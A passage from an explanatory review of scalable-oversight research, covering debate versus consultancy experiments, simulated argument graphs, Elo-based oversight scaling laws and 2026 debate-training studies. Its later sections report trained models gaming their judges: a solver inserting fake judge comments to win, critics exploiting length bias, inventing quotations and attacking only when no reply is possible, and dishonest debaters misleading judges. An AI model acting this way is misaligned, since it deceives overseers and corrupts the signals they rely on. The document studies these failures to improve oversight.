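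With these judges, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. When the judge could see which class the first player had named, consultancy reached 94.4% on MNIST, and debates in which each side revealed its two cells together reached between 93.4% and about 94%, depending on the scoring rule. On whitened FashionMNIST, consultancy reached 75.5% and these debates reached 75.4% to 76.2%. In one CIFAR-10 run, debate was ahead by about a point, a difference the researchers estimate is not statistically significant.

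Debates with four alternating moves scored much lower, at about 88% to 89% on MNIST. The researchers found no clear explanation. Limited search may be the cause, since these players considered only six cells per move, and the two formats scored almost the same under perfect play with a frozen judge.

The trained judges learned mostly to believe the class they were shown. They could do this because training penalised them for accepting a false claim that the visible cells contradicted, so the player usually did best by naming the true class. More search now helped the consultant as well, whereas stronger optimisation against a frozen judge had made the consultant worse. On whitened FashionMNIST, in a separate set of runs, the consultant's policy accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.6% when it searched 1,296 sets of cells instead of 324.

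The researchers also trained judges that couldn't see the named class, as in 2018. On MNIST, the consultancy judge classified 95.8% of images correctly and the best debate judge 92.3%. Debate judges did better when they knew which player had revealed each cell. In one comparison, hiding this lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 87.0%. The difference nearly disappeared when judges could see the named class, so knowing who revealed each cell may only have helped them guess which digit the first player was defending, rather than make use of the opposition between the players.

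In the last variation, the players attached a one-bit signal to each cell as a minimal form of argument. They used the signals mostly to repeat the first player's claim, and the judge's accuracy changed by at most about one point. The researchers suggest that arguments help so little in this game because a judge with unlimited computing power who sees only a few cells could work out every argument about those cells for itself. Arguments should help most when the judge has the evidence but can't process it. If that is right, the image game is a poor test of the complexity argument, because the game creates an information gap and the argument concerns a reasoning gap.

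### What carries over to other tasks

Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed. They thought training it alongside the players would be a particularly bad test of debate, because that requires knowing the truth during the game, and debate is meant for cases where nobody does. The 2026 researchers accept that their trained judges are unrealistic and use them to find out why debate works. If debate beats consultancy only when the judge is easy to exploit, its advantage doesn't come from the mechanism in the theory.

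On a fuzzy task, the judge would probably be more like the frozen one, because people have biases that training can't fully remove and there are no true labels to train them on. Protecting the judge from an over-optimised consultant could then matter a great deal, however that protection works. The unoptimised consultant might also be a much weaker rival to debate. It does well on these images because a few random cells usually point towards the right class. The researchers note that random lines from a book would rarely answer a particular question about it. Averaging many people's judgements of those lines could even favour the wrong answer. The near-tie between debate and the unoptimised consultant may therefore be as specific to images as debate's success in 2018.

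The researchers don't rule out that debate has a real advantage with more capable judges or in other settings. They expect their advice on designing experiments to carry over better than their scores:

- Train the judge, and train it to produce the answer itself. When they trained judges to say only whether the first player's claim was correct, policy accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing, in ten of thirteen cases.
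- Let both players give the same answer, since on open-ended questions it is hard to tell whether two answers really differ. But have the critic commit only after all the evidence is out. When critics committed early, they often named the same digit as the first player. Neither side then had any reason to reveal useful cells, and judges that couldn't see the named digits scored about 58%, slightly below the result for random cells.
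- Before comparing debate with consultancy, check that a consultant can actually gain by deceiving the judge. If honesty already earns the most reward, debate has little to correct.

The advice to train the judge is hard to follow outside multiple-choice questions. The researchers' judge learned by spreading its confidence over ten classes, and they don't know how to set up the same training when the answer could be any text.

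## Simulated argument graphs and oversight games

A program can search every possible debate about a picture with 36 cells. But a question about AI research may depend on thousands of claims, and nobody has an answer key for questions that large. Experimenters can test debate on smaller questions and hope that the results hold for larger ones. Proofs about debate can apply to questions of any size, but they need assumptions that are hard to check, such as the stability assumption in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

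Researchers who publish their code under the name Stagira Labs proposed synthetic scalable oversight as a way around both problems. *Scalable Oversight*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, dates the proposal to 14 July 2026. The researchers replace the real question with an artificial network of claims, of any size they like, and train very small neural networks to argue or cooperate inside it. These agents only choose what to do with the claims and never read or write text. The researchers know the correct answer because they built the network of claims.

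### A debate about four claims

Suppose the tenant now wants to know whether the flat is worth the rent. In the simulation, "the flat is worth the rent" and every claim that bears on it are nodes in a network called a factor graph. Numerical weights on the nodes and links represent the judge's opinions, such as how likely she finds a claim and how much it would change her mind about another.

In a simple case, three claims bear on the question, and the tenant starts out undecided and believes every claim she hears. Her odds that the flat is worth the rent quadruple if she learns that it is near her office, triple if she learns that the neighbours are quiet, and fall to a sixth of what they were if she learns that the boiler is failing. Each debater may raise one claim, so one raises the office and the other the boiler.

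| What the judge hears | Odds that the flat is worth the rent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| The office and the boiler | 4 : 6 | 40% |
| All three claims | 12 : 6 | 67% |

The debate leaves the tenant at 40%, but she would have reached 67% if she had heard everything. Neither debater made a mistake. The case against the flat rests on one strong argument and the case for it on two weaker ones, so a short debate favours the wrong side. The researchers would train debaters on many such networks and measure this gap. If the gap stays small, they would expect ordinary debate to work in practice.

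The gap can depend on the size of the problem. Suppose the case for the flat consists of several minor advantages, each of which doubles the odds. A debate with one claim per side ends at 2:6, or 25%, however many advantages there are. With two advantages, the verdict on all the claims is 4:6, or 40%, so the debate still favours the right side. With six, it is 64:6, or 91%, so the debate favours the wrong side. Someone who tested debate only on the smaller question would miss this failure, which the simulation is meant to expose.

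This model defines the "correct" answer as whatever the judge would conclude after hearing every argument, which is questionable for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. If the tenant greatly overrates short commutes, that error is built into her weights and affects the 67% as much as the 40%. The model can measure the error from hearing too few arguments, but it can't represent a judge who would still be wrong after hearing all of them. Calculating the exact verdict on all the claims can also become infeasible in a large, densely linked network.

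The researchers also sketch two more elaborate models. In one, the debaters attach numerical signals to claims, which might come to mean "this has a 70% chance of being true" or "the debate depends on this". A program then searches for debate rules whose final estimate comes closest to the verdict on all the claims. In the other, some nodes are experiments with a cost, and the agents debate how the experiments will turn out. The rules score well if they lead to accurate predictions without much spending on experiments. The researchers have not yet run any of these debate models.

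### Theorem proving in miniature

What they have run is a simulation of agents proving theorems together. They chose mathematics because formal arguments in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, are easier to model than arguments in English. The experiment had four steps:

1. **Represent the problem as a network.** Each theorem has two nodes, one for its being true and one for its being false. The links between nodes represent how much a proof of one statement would help an agent prove another. The researchers fix in advance which theorems are true, hide this from the agents, and mark some theorems as targets.
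2. **Generate networks at random.** The researchers used the Barabási–Albert model, which adds nodes one at a time and tends to connect each new node to those that already have many links. The result is a few central theorems and many peripheral ones. A further random draw sets the truth values and the strength of the links.
3. **Train agents inside them.** An agent sees only a few theorems at a time. It can try to prove a statement, propose a new one, or estimate whether one is true, and it can share its results with the others. The neural networks had fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, so dozens of complete training runs took only minutes on eight graphics processors.
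4. **Search for a good reward rule.** Another tiny network, with fewer than 500 parameters, calculates each agent's reward from facts such as who proved a theorem, who first proposed it and whether it was a target. A search program varies this network, trains agents under each version, and favours the versions whose agents prove more targets sooner.

The program searched about 4,000 reward rules. The best one beat three that the researchers had designed by hand: rewarding every agent when anyone proves a target, running a prediction market, and rewarding every proof regardless of its use. The researchers have not yet worked out what the winning rule does. The program also selected the rule for its score in these artificial networks, so part of its lead may come from their peculiarities.

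This result is only weak evidence about oversight, because the agents had no reason to deceive anyone and no weak judge had to decide whether a proof was correct. The experiment does show that the method uses little enough compute to compare thousands of rules, which would take a great deal more with full-sized language models.

### Arguments that nobody writes down

The researchers call choosing a realistic network the most important and hardest part of the method. The example of the flat shows why the choice matters. If the claim about quiet neighbours is replaced with the claim that the tenant would save an hour of travel a day, the new claim adds nothing once she has accepted that the office is near, because it mostly repeats that point. The verdict on all the claims is then 4 : 6, or 40%, the same as the verdict after the short debate. Under the same debate rules, the two verdicts differ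 by 27 percentage points in the original network and do not differ in this one. The researchers also warn that a protocol might look excellent if arguments are highly clustered and terrible if they are not.

They chose the Barabási–Albert model partly because the internet and academic citation networks also have a few heavily linked nodes. They would like to fit such models to real data, such as mathlib, a large library of Lean proofs. But people decide what goes into a library. Mathlib excludes second proofs of a theorem because one is enough to establish it, although a different proof might generalise more usefully. Mathematicians also don't record useless theorems.

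These omissions can change which reward rule looks best. If every theorem in the simulation is worth proving, rewarding agents for any proof seems sensible. But if the simulation also includes a large supply of nearly useless theorems, as real mathematics does, agents can earn their rewards by proving those and leave the targets unproved.

This problem may be worse for debate than for mathematics. Published arguments are mostly ones that somebody thought worth making, but a dishonest debater needs misleading ones, such as the obfuscated arguments in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates. A network fitted to textbooks or research papers would contain few misleading arguments, so debate would look safer in it than it really is.

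As one remedy, the researchers suggest having language models write down many statements relevant to a problem and say how they are connected. This should give a less selective sample, but it takes far more resources than using an existing library. They also suggest comparing the ideas that stronger and weaker models produce on the same task. Weaker models' ideas are probably less relevant, so the trend might indicate what kinds of arguments even a weak model would leave out.

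Neither remedy fully solves the problem of size. The researchers can generate a network a thousand times larger than any they have data on, but they must assume that its statistics follow from those of the smaller ones. Questions people can't answer might involve longer chains of reasoning, or more arguments that depend on each other, than questions they can. The simulation still relies on a guess about what such questions are like, but that guess is easier to examine than one about how debate performs on them, since researchers can vary the network and see whether the result changes.

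### Checking the simulation against real debates

The researchers propose ranking several debate protocols in the simulation and comparing that ranking with one from debates between language models on questions with known answers. If the rankings match, they think the simulation should be reliable. For mathematics, they have a more direct test in mind, in which the trained agents would decide what to do next and real language models would do the proving. They regard this as the ultimate check on the simulation but have not yet run it.

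The rankings from language models would have to come from experiments that test every protocol in the same way. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that existing experiments, particularly those on debate, don't generalise to other protocols, and offer a common framework for comparison. For theorem proving, the nearest counterpart to the simulated market is in *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, where Constantine, Pan and Ganesh describe a system in which market signals coordinate language-model agents, and profits and losses determine which agents survive. Their preliminary experiments examine whether this produces more profitable agents, not whether a market beats a team reward.

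A match between rankings would also be weak evidence if it covered only a few protocols. A simulation unrelated to real debates would rank two protocols correctly half the time by chance, and four protocols one time in 24. The order can also depend on the judge. In the image experiments, debate's lead over consultancy disappeared once the judge learned from the game. A simulation useful for choosing a protocol should reproduce that change too.

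### Success rates and the skill gap

Overseers will also face AI systems further ahead of them than any in today's experiments. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how an overseer's chance of success changes with this gap in skill. They wanted numerical failure rates for oversight, like those regulators set for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

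They borrowed the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. Each language model received two ratings per game, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the opponent. If the ratings are E_G for the overseer and E_H for the opponent, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time. This falls to 36% when the overseer is 100 points behind and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

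These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general skill, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected game ratings to be flat among models with too little general skill to play at all, rise in a straight line as general skill increases above that level, and become flat again once models play perfectly. The slope of the rising part matters most. If it is 2, a model that gains 100 points in general skill gains 200 points at the game.

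They first tried this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The winning strategy is to stop at 1, 6, 11 and 16, since the opponent can never get from one of these numbers to the next. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the researchers played the programs against each other. The ratings showed the expected pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. But the game involves no oversight, and its perfect strategy sets a ceiling on performance that a fuzzy task may not have.

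Engels and colleagues then used four games in which one side does act as an overseer. The first was debate, with the judge as the overseer. The second was Mafia, a party game in which a group had to identify a hidden player. The other two were a code review and a fictional scenario with a language model as referee. The table shows how ratings changed with general skill, and the estimated success rate when the opponent is 400 points ahead of the overseer in general skill.

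| Game | Overseer's rating | Opponent's rating | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Code review | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Fictional scenario | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

If both sides gain the same amount of general skill, the overseer's position improves in debate and gets worse in code review, so a developer who had studied only debate would draw the wrong conclusion about code review. The code-review curve is also hard to interpret, because stronger opponents gained mainly by producing valid entries more often. Among valid entries, the overseer's success rate was no lower against stronger opponents.

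The 51.7% estimate for debate at this gap in skill is also barely better than chance, because a judge who tosses a coin between two debaters is right 50% of the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so a direct comparison with their success rates overstates how well debate does.

In their estimates, Engels and colleagues assume that the overseer can work through intermediate models. It checks a slightly stronger model, which then checks a still stronger one, and so on. Adding steps narrows the gap at each one, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the final opponent is 500 points ahead in general skill and 300 points ahead at the game, and all slopes are 1. By their formula, a single step succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of the time. With three, each succeeds 55% of the time, but all three succeed only 16% of the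 time, so two steps are best. The figures in the table use the best number of steps for each game.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps, and they acknowledge that errors in a real chain could build up or cancel out. The headline figures also extrapolate to a gap of 400 points, which is larger than the gap between any two models in the experiment. The 14 models spanned only 274 points, from a Chatbot Arena rating of 1103 for the weakest to 1377 for the strongest, a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. The estimates also assume that the straight lines continue indefinitely, although in the counting game they levelled off.

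Even within debate, the curves varied between collections of questions. Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each of four collections and hid the source texts from the judge. More capable judges did better on questions about common misconceptions, long stories and artificial logic puzzles. On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, the ratings of both judges and debaters stayed mostly flat. With so few questions, some of this difference may be due to chance.

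## Debate about a text the judge cannot read, and about problems the judge can see

Much of the early evidence that debate works in ordinary language comes from experiments between 2022 and 2024 in which debaters argued over reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories. The first two experiments found no benefit. Later ones found a benefit after the researchers hid the story from the judge and recruited or built better debaters. When other researchers tested debate on mathematics and logic problems, which the judge could see, most of the benefit over letting the judge answer alone disappeared.

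### A story, a question and two quotes

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words. In its hard subset, most people given 45 seconds with the text chose a wrong answer, while people with unlimited time usually chose the right one. Debate experiments use only the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer for each question.

One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship carrying off a group of people. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The debater defending the wrong answer can quote the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and add that bounty hunters would feel the same way. The opponent can quote the ship's line "My masters merely wish to question and examine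 you." A judge who has never seen the story can then make a good guess. In the later experiments, software verified the quotes, so debaters could misinterpret the story but couldn't pass off an invented line as real.

### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

The earliest experiments didn't hide the story completely. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to argue for one answer or the other and to pick up to three supporting quotes. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question. On questions whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone. Adding the quotes raised this to 73.3%, but adding the arguments as well didn't raise it further (71.7%). Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up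 survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

The researchers suspected the arguments had failed because they didn't respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a rebuttal to each argument and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and quotes, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers gave judges a strong incentive to abstain if unsure, the ratio of right to wrong answers was the same with and without the debate.

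Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away from the judge altogether. They also recruited stronger debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team. Each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn, so a round revealed no more than about 1.8% of an average story. The judge could question both sides and chose when to stop. Her score was

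score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who settled on 80% for the correct answer after two extra rounds scored −0.42. One who said 50% at the start and stopped scored −1.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy, so judges of consultancies would have scored better on average by always answering 50%. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the participants changed over those months.

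When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so an opponent had little to expose. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with only 13% for GPT-4, and judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer than when it defended a wrong one. GPT-4 also quoted far less of the story than the human experts did.

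In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate between language models helped judges answer questions about a story they could not read. They made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the best. Model judges were 76% accurate with debate and 48% accurate with neither the story nor a debate. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. Debate also led to more accurate answers than consultancy. The researchers had to correct for biases in the model judges, including a preference for longer arguments and a tendency to believe unverified quotes despite warnings.

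Their most important finding for oversight was that, on these stories, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

Choosing the best of several arguments is only a substitute for training. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier tried to train debaters by reinforcement learning and found no rise in judge accuracy as the debaters improved (*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*). In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to imitate earlier debates, then had it debate copies of itself. They rewarded each speech according to how confident the judge would be in the speaker's answer at the end, so the reward never depended on the correct answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts. Debate training raised its accuracy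 by four percentage points.

Arnesen and colleagues also added stronger baselines. In one, "double consultancy", the judge reads a case for each answer side by side, but neither consultant sees the other's case or can rebut it. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so much of debate's lead came from showing the judge both cases, and rebuttal added less. Debate still had one clear advantage, which was that training debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate, while training consultants did not under any version of consultancy.

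### The same protocols with nothing hidden

All these results depend on one kind of question and, from 2023 onwards, on one kind of gap between judge and debater. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they held for other kinds of question and gap. This Google DeepMind study came two years before the group's work on debate training and used nine tasks with 128 questions each.

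In three of the tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see: QuALITY, BoolQ, and a version of GPQA (very difficult science questions) with a text that explains the answer. In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw: GPQA without the text, college-level questions on many subjects, questions about common misconceptions, artificial logic puzzles, and a set combining mathematics and coding. The ninth used college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and consultants, and four models served as judges.

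Debate beat consultancy in all three groups of tasks. The researchers warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a more demanding baseline, since a protocol that can't beat it isn't helping the judge. The table compares debate with a judge answering alone on the text tasks.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
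|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

The middle two rows matter most for oversight, because those judges were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. When nothing was hidden from the judges, one gained a little from debate and the other may not have gained at all. On the image questions, debate wasn't significantly different from the judge answering alone either, but only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images, so the judge was no weaker than the debaters.

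The link between persuasive debaters and accurate judges also weakened. Stronger debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts when the article was hidden, but there was little trend when it wasn't. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, which counts against the theory that debate helps judges because the debaters respond to each other.

Debate looked better when the stronger model chose which answer to defend, because the judge was much more likely to notice a wrong choice if an opponent objected to it. This is valuable in training, but judges also rejected more correct answers in debate. Overall, open consultancy gave more accurate verdicts than open debate on the hidden-article tasks and about equally accurate ones on the rest.

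Kenton and colleagues remain fairly optimistic. They note that developers train models to answer questions directly but rarely to judge debates, so some training in judging might change the comparison. They also did not train the debaters, and all the models they used had already been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers.

A replication on grade-school mathematics had much the same results. The researchers generated 100 wrong answers with matching working, paired them with the correct solutions, and had seven models debate in front of four judges. Debate slightly beat consultancy but didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone. Judges were not more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

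The last result is weaker than it looks because the persuasiveness ratings were odd. GPT-4o came last or second to last among the seven debaters with three of the four judges, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, came first with two of them. Judges also tended to favour debaters related to themselves. The ratings probably reflect the judges' tastes more than skill in mathematical argument, so there was little reason to expect accuracy to rise with them. The replication shows that the link found on stories can't be assumed for mathematics, but not what would happen with debaters who win by finding real errors.

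By 2026, researchers were studying the limits of debate itself, as in Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that hiding information from the judge is a poor substitute for a gap in ability between the judge and the debaters. They used expert-level questions on which two stronger models disagreed and at least one was right. Under standard debate, judges were correct 49.2% of the time, about the same as if they had picked between the two answers at random.

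Jiang and colleagues then let the models look for the crux of their disagreement and revise their answers, and accuracy rose to 62.1%. This leaves much of the decision to the models, since a judge will usually accept an answer they both endorse. The method assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. Debate was invented for cases where a model isn't, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is as vulnerable as debate in those cases.

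Debate sometimes helps even when the judge can see everything. Carro and colleagues found that it helped human judges on questions about unfamiliar technologies, though its effect on weaker model judges was mixed.

### Fetching evidence and checking reasoning

The most likely reason the transfer failed is that quotations can give the judge missing information but can't make up for weaker reasoning. When the judge can't read the story, the debaters search it on the judge's behalf, and each has an incentive to find what the other left out.

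The mistakes in Michael and colleagues' experiment fit this account. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater hadn't presented important evidence when it was needed. But retrieval wasn't the whole story. Judges missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the mistaken debates, and in 29% the dishonest debater had played on a false intuition. (A single mistake could have several causes.)

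Suppose instead that the judge can see the whole problem from the start. A coat costs £40 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. The answer is £50, but one debater says £48, because 20% of £40 is £8. The other debater can point out that 20% off £48 leaves £38.40, which proves £48 wrong to a judge who can check the sum. But that judge could probably have solved the problem alone, and a judge who can't check the sum has only the debaters' confident claims to go on.

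Debate can help only in the cases in between, where the judge can confirm a step she wouldn't have thought of herself. The theory of debate predicts many such cases, because debaters can narrow a long dispute to one small step. But there may be few on the short questions that researchers have mostly used.

A rival explanation is that judges in the story debates had more room to improve. They started with almost no idea of the answer, with initial estimates between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases. Judges who can see the problem often begin well above chance. If this explanation is right, debate should also help on visible problems, provided the judge is bad enough at them.

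Some evidence suggests that it does. In the 2026 training study described earlier, Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from their judges, but weakened one by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. An extra turn of debate then kept that judge more reliable during training and improved the model's answers, although early tests with the normal judge had found no benefit from the extra turn.

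The 2024 experiments can't separate these explanations, because hiding the article both withheld information from the judge and lowered the judge's accuracy before the debate. A cleaner test would compare debates about a hidden text with debates about a hard problem the judge can see, using judges who are equally accurate beforehand.

### When nobody can read everything

Defenders of the hidden-text experiments can reasonably reply that real supervisors often lack information. An AI agent that works for a week may leave millions of lines of logs, and a legal dispute may depend on one email among thousands. The supervisor could understand any page of this material but will never read most of it, so she needs the relevant evidence fetched for her.

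Michael and colleagues make a version of this argument. Their debates revealed only 3.5% of a story on average, so judges weren't getting answers right by reading the whole story through quotes. The researchers also expect dishonest consultants to find it easier to hide evidence in larger bodies of text, which would make an opponent more valuable. However, in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, every judge did better by reading the article than by watching a debate about it. That is a reason to let supervisors read whatever they can, but it doesn't help with material that is too long to read.

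However, this reply applies only when there is a record that the debaters can quote and the judge can trust. An email archive may qualify, but what a model knows from its training doesn't, because there is no text to quote. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) used a "blind" judge who had to rely on the debaters' descriptions of an image, and warns that an eloquent model can mislead such a judge by describing things that aren't there. A 5,000-word story is also short enough for both debaters to know thoroughly, but in a million lines of logs, the honest debater may miss the line that matters.

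A supervisor would probably also do some checking herself. A 2026 experiment suggests that a little checking can do harm. The experimenter had a language model invent three fictional continents, with histories and political systems, and write 106 questions about them. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated each question three times. The judge couldn't read the descriptions of the continents, but could ask another model whether the text supported particular statements. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

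| Checks allowed | Judge with 70 billion parameters | Judge with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

For the larger judge, a single check raised the number of wrong verdicts from 6 to 28 out of 318. In about 60% of the verdicts that checking turned from right to wrong, the checker had given a bad answer. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the right reply was "not addressed", but the checker said no and the honest debater lost credibility. The smaller judge's new mistakes mostly came from confirming a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusting the rest of the argument.

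A better checker would remove many of the larger judge's errors. The smaller judge's mistake is harder to fix, and people make it too. Twenty checks eliminated the errors, but in a sample of only 39 debates. Oddly, the larger judge picked the right side 98% of the time with no checks, even though the debates were about places it had never heard of. The experimenter reported no test in which the judge saw only the two answers, so the judge may have been able to recognise the correct ones from how they were written.

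Quotes can't settle some questions, even for a supervisor with a perfect search engine. Michael and colleagues used only questions on which careful readers had agreed, but their debaters still rated about one in ten as ambiguous or arguable. In those cases judges tried to work out what the question's author had in mind, which was sensible because the author's answer decided their score. A supervisor who asks whether an agent behaved reasonably has no such answer to work out, because what counts as reasonable depends on her own aims and circumstances. The researchers note that debaters might talk her into a framing of the question that works against her interests.

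## Debate on mathematics, code and logic with strong models

Most early experiments in which the judge could see the whole problem used models from 2024 or earlier and did not train the debaters. In 2026, four teams ran new experiments with stronger models on tasks with answer keys. The judge saw the whole problem, one model wrote its own answer instead of defending an assigned one, and a second model criticised that answer. All four teams found that a critic can help, but the two that trained their debaters found opposite effects on the judge's reliability.

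### Training a solver against a critic

Kenton and colleagues call the solver Alice and the critic Bob. Both are the same Gemini model with different instructions, so training updates a single set of weights for both roles. Alice receives a problem similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. She reasons in private and writes a solution. Bob reads the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique. A smaller Gemini model, which the researchers never update, then judges whether Alice's final answer is correct.

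Bob gains nothing by admitting that Alice is right, because he can gain only what she loses. The researchers first told him to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything. When they instead told him to make the strongest case against Alice, he ended up behaving the same way.

After training, a developer would keep only Alice's first answer, so Kenton and colleagues don't much mind if Bob lies. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and they expect Bob's attacks to work best on solutions with real flaws.

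In the baseline, which has no Bob, Alice learned to cheat by inserting comments written as if by the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Alice trained against Bob, she didn't learn to impersonate the judge or a critic, though she still took shortcuts.

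The baseline's best accuracy was 4.7 percentage points below that of a model trained on the answer key. Debate closed 2.1 of those points, which is the 45% recovery given earlier. That percentage is sensitive to small changes in accuracy because the gap is so small, and the researchers trained only one model on the answer key, compared with three baseline models and four debate models. If that one model had peaked a percentage point higher or lower, the same debate result would have counted as a 37% or 57% recovery. The researchers put the probability that debate has a higher peak than the baseline at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

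Comparing peaks favors the baseline, which got worse after its peak. However, the debate runs learned more slowly. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The three baseline runs differed in their random seed, so they don't show whether a baseline trained as slowly would also have taken longer to get worse. Slower learning could explain part of debate's stability, though it less obviously explains the higher peak.

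The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers. With training, Alice soon began ignoring the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The same thing happened in the baseline, so debate can't be the only cause. A prompt is also much easier to train away than a deceptive habit that a model has already learned.

### Critics that hack the judge

These results depended on keeping Bob's critiques short. In early runs with no length limit, his critiques grew much longer, the judge sided with him on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards long arguments, and Bob had learned to exploit this. The researchers then penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits kept training stable, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues think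 that players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

The 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error. It also didn't make Bob a good critic. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems, wrote in capital letters and told the judge that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

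Bob behaved worse in the experiment with a deliberately weakened judge. He invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and her accuracy nearly matched what she had reached with the normal judge and no reply. The extra turn helped even though neither player argued well and Alice's replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

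A smaller experiment the same year let the critic write more. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the longer version of their game, the critic spoke both before and after a reply from the solver, and each turn could run to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. The critic learned to condemn nearly every solution in emotive language. It also learned to agree with the solver in its first turn and denounce the solution in its last, when the solver could no longer answer. After about 50 steps of training, the judge's accuracy fell sharply because it was rejecting more and more correct solutions. Yet the solver's accuracy kept rising and surpassed that of a solver trained without a critic.

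Training can continue to favour correct solutions even when the judge rejects most of them, because it compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the ones that score above average. For example, a judge might at first accept 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later, under the critic's influence, accept only 30% and 10%. A correct solution would then still be three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one.

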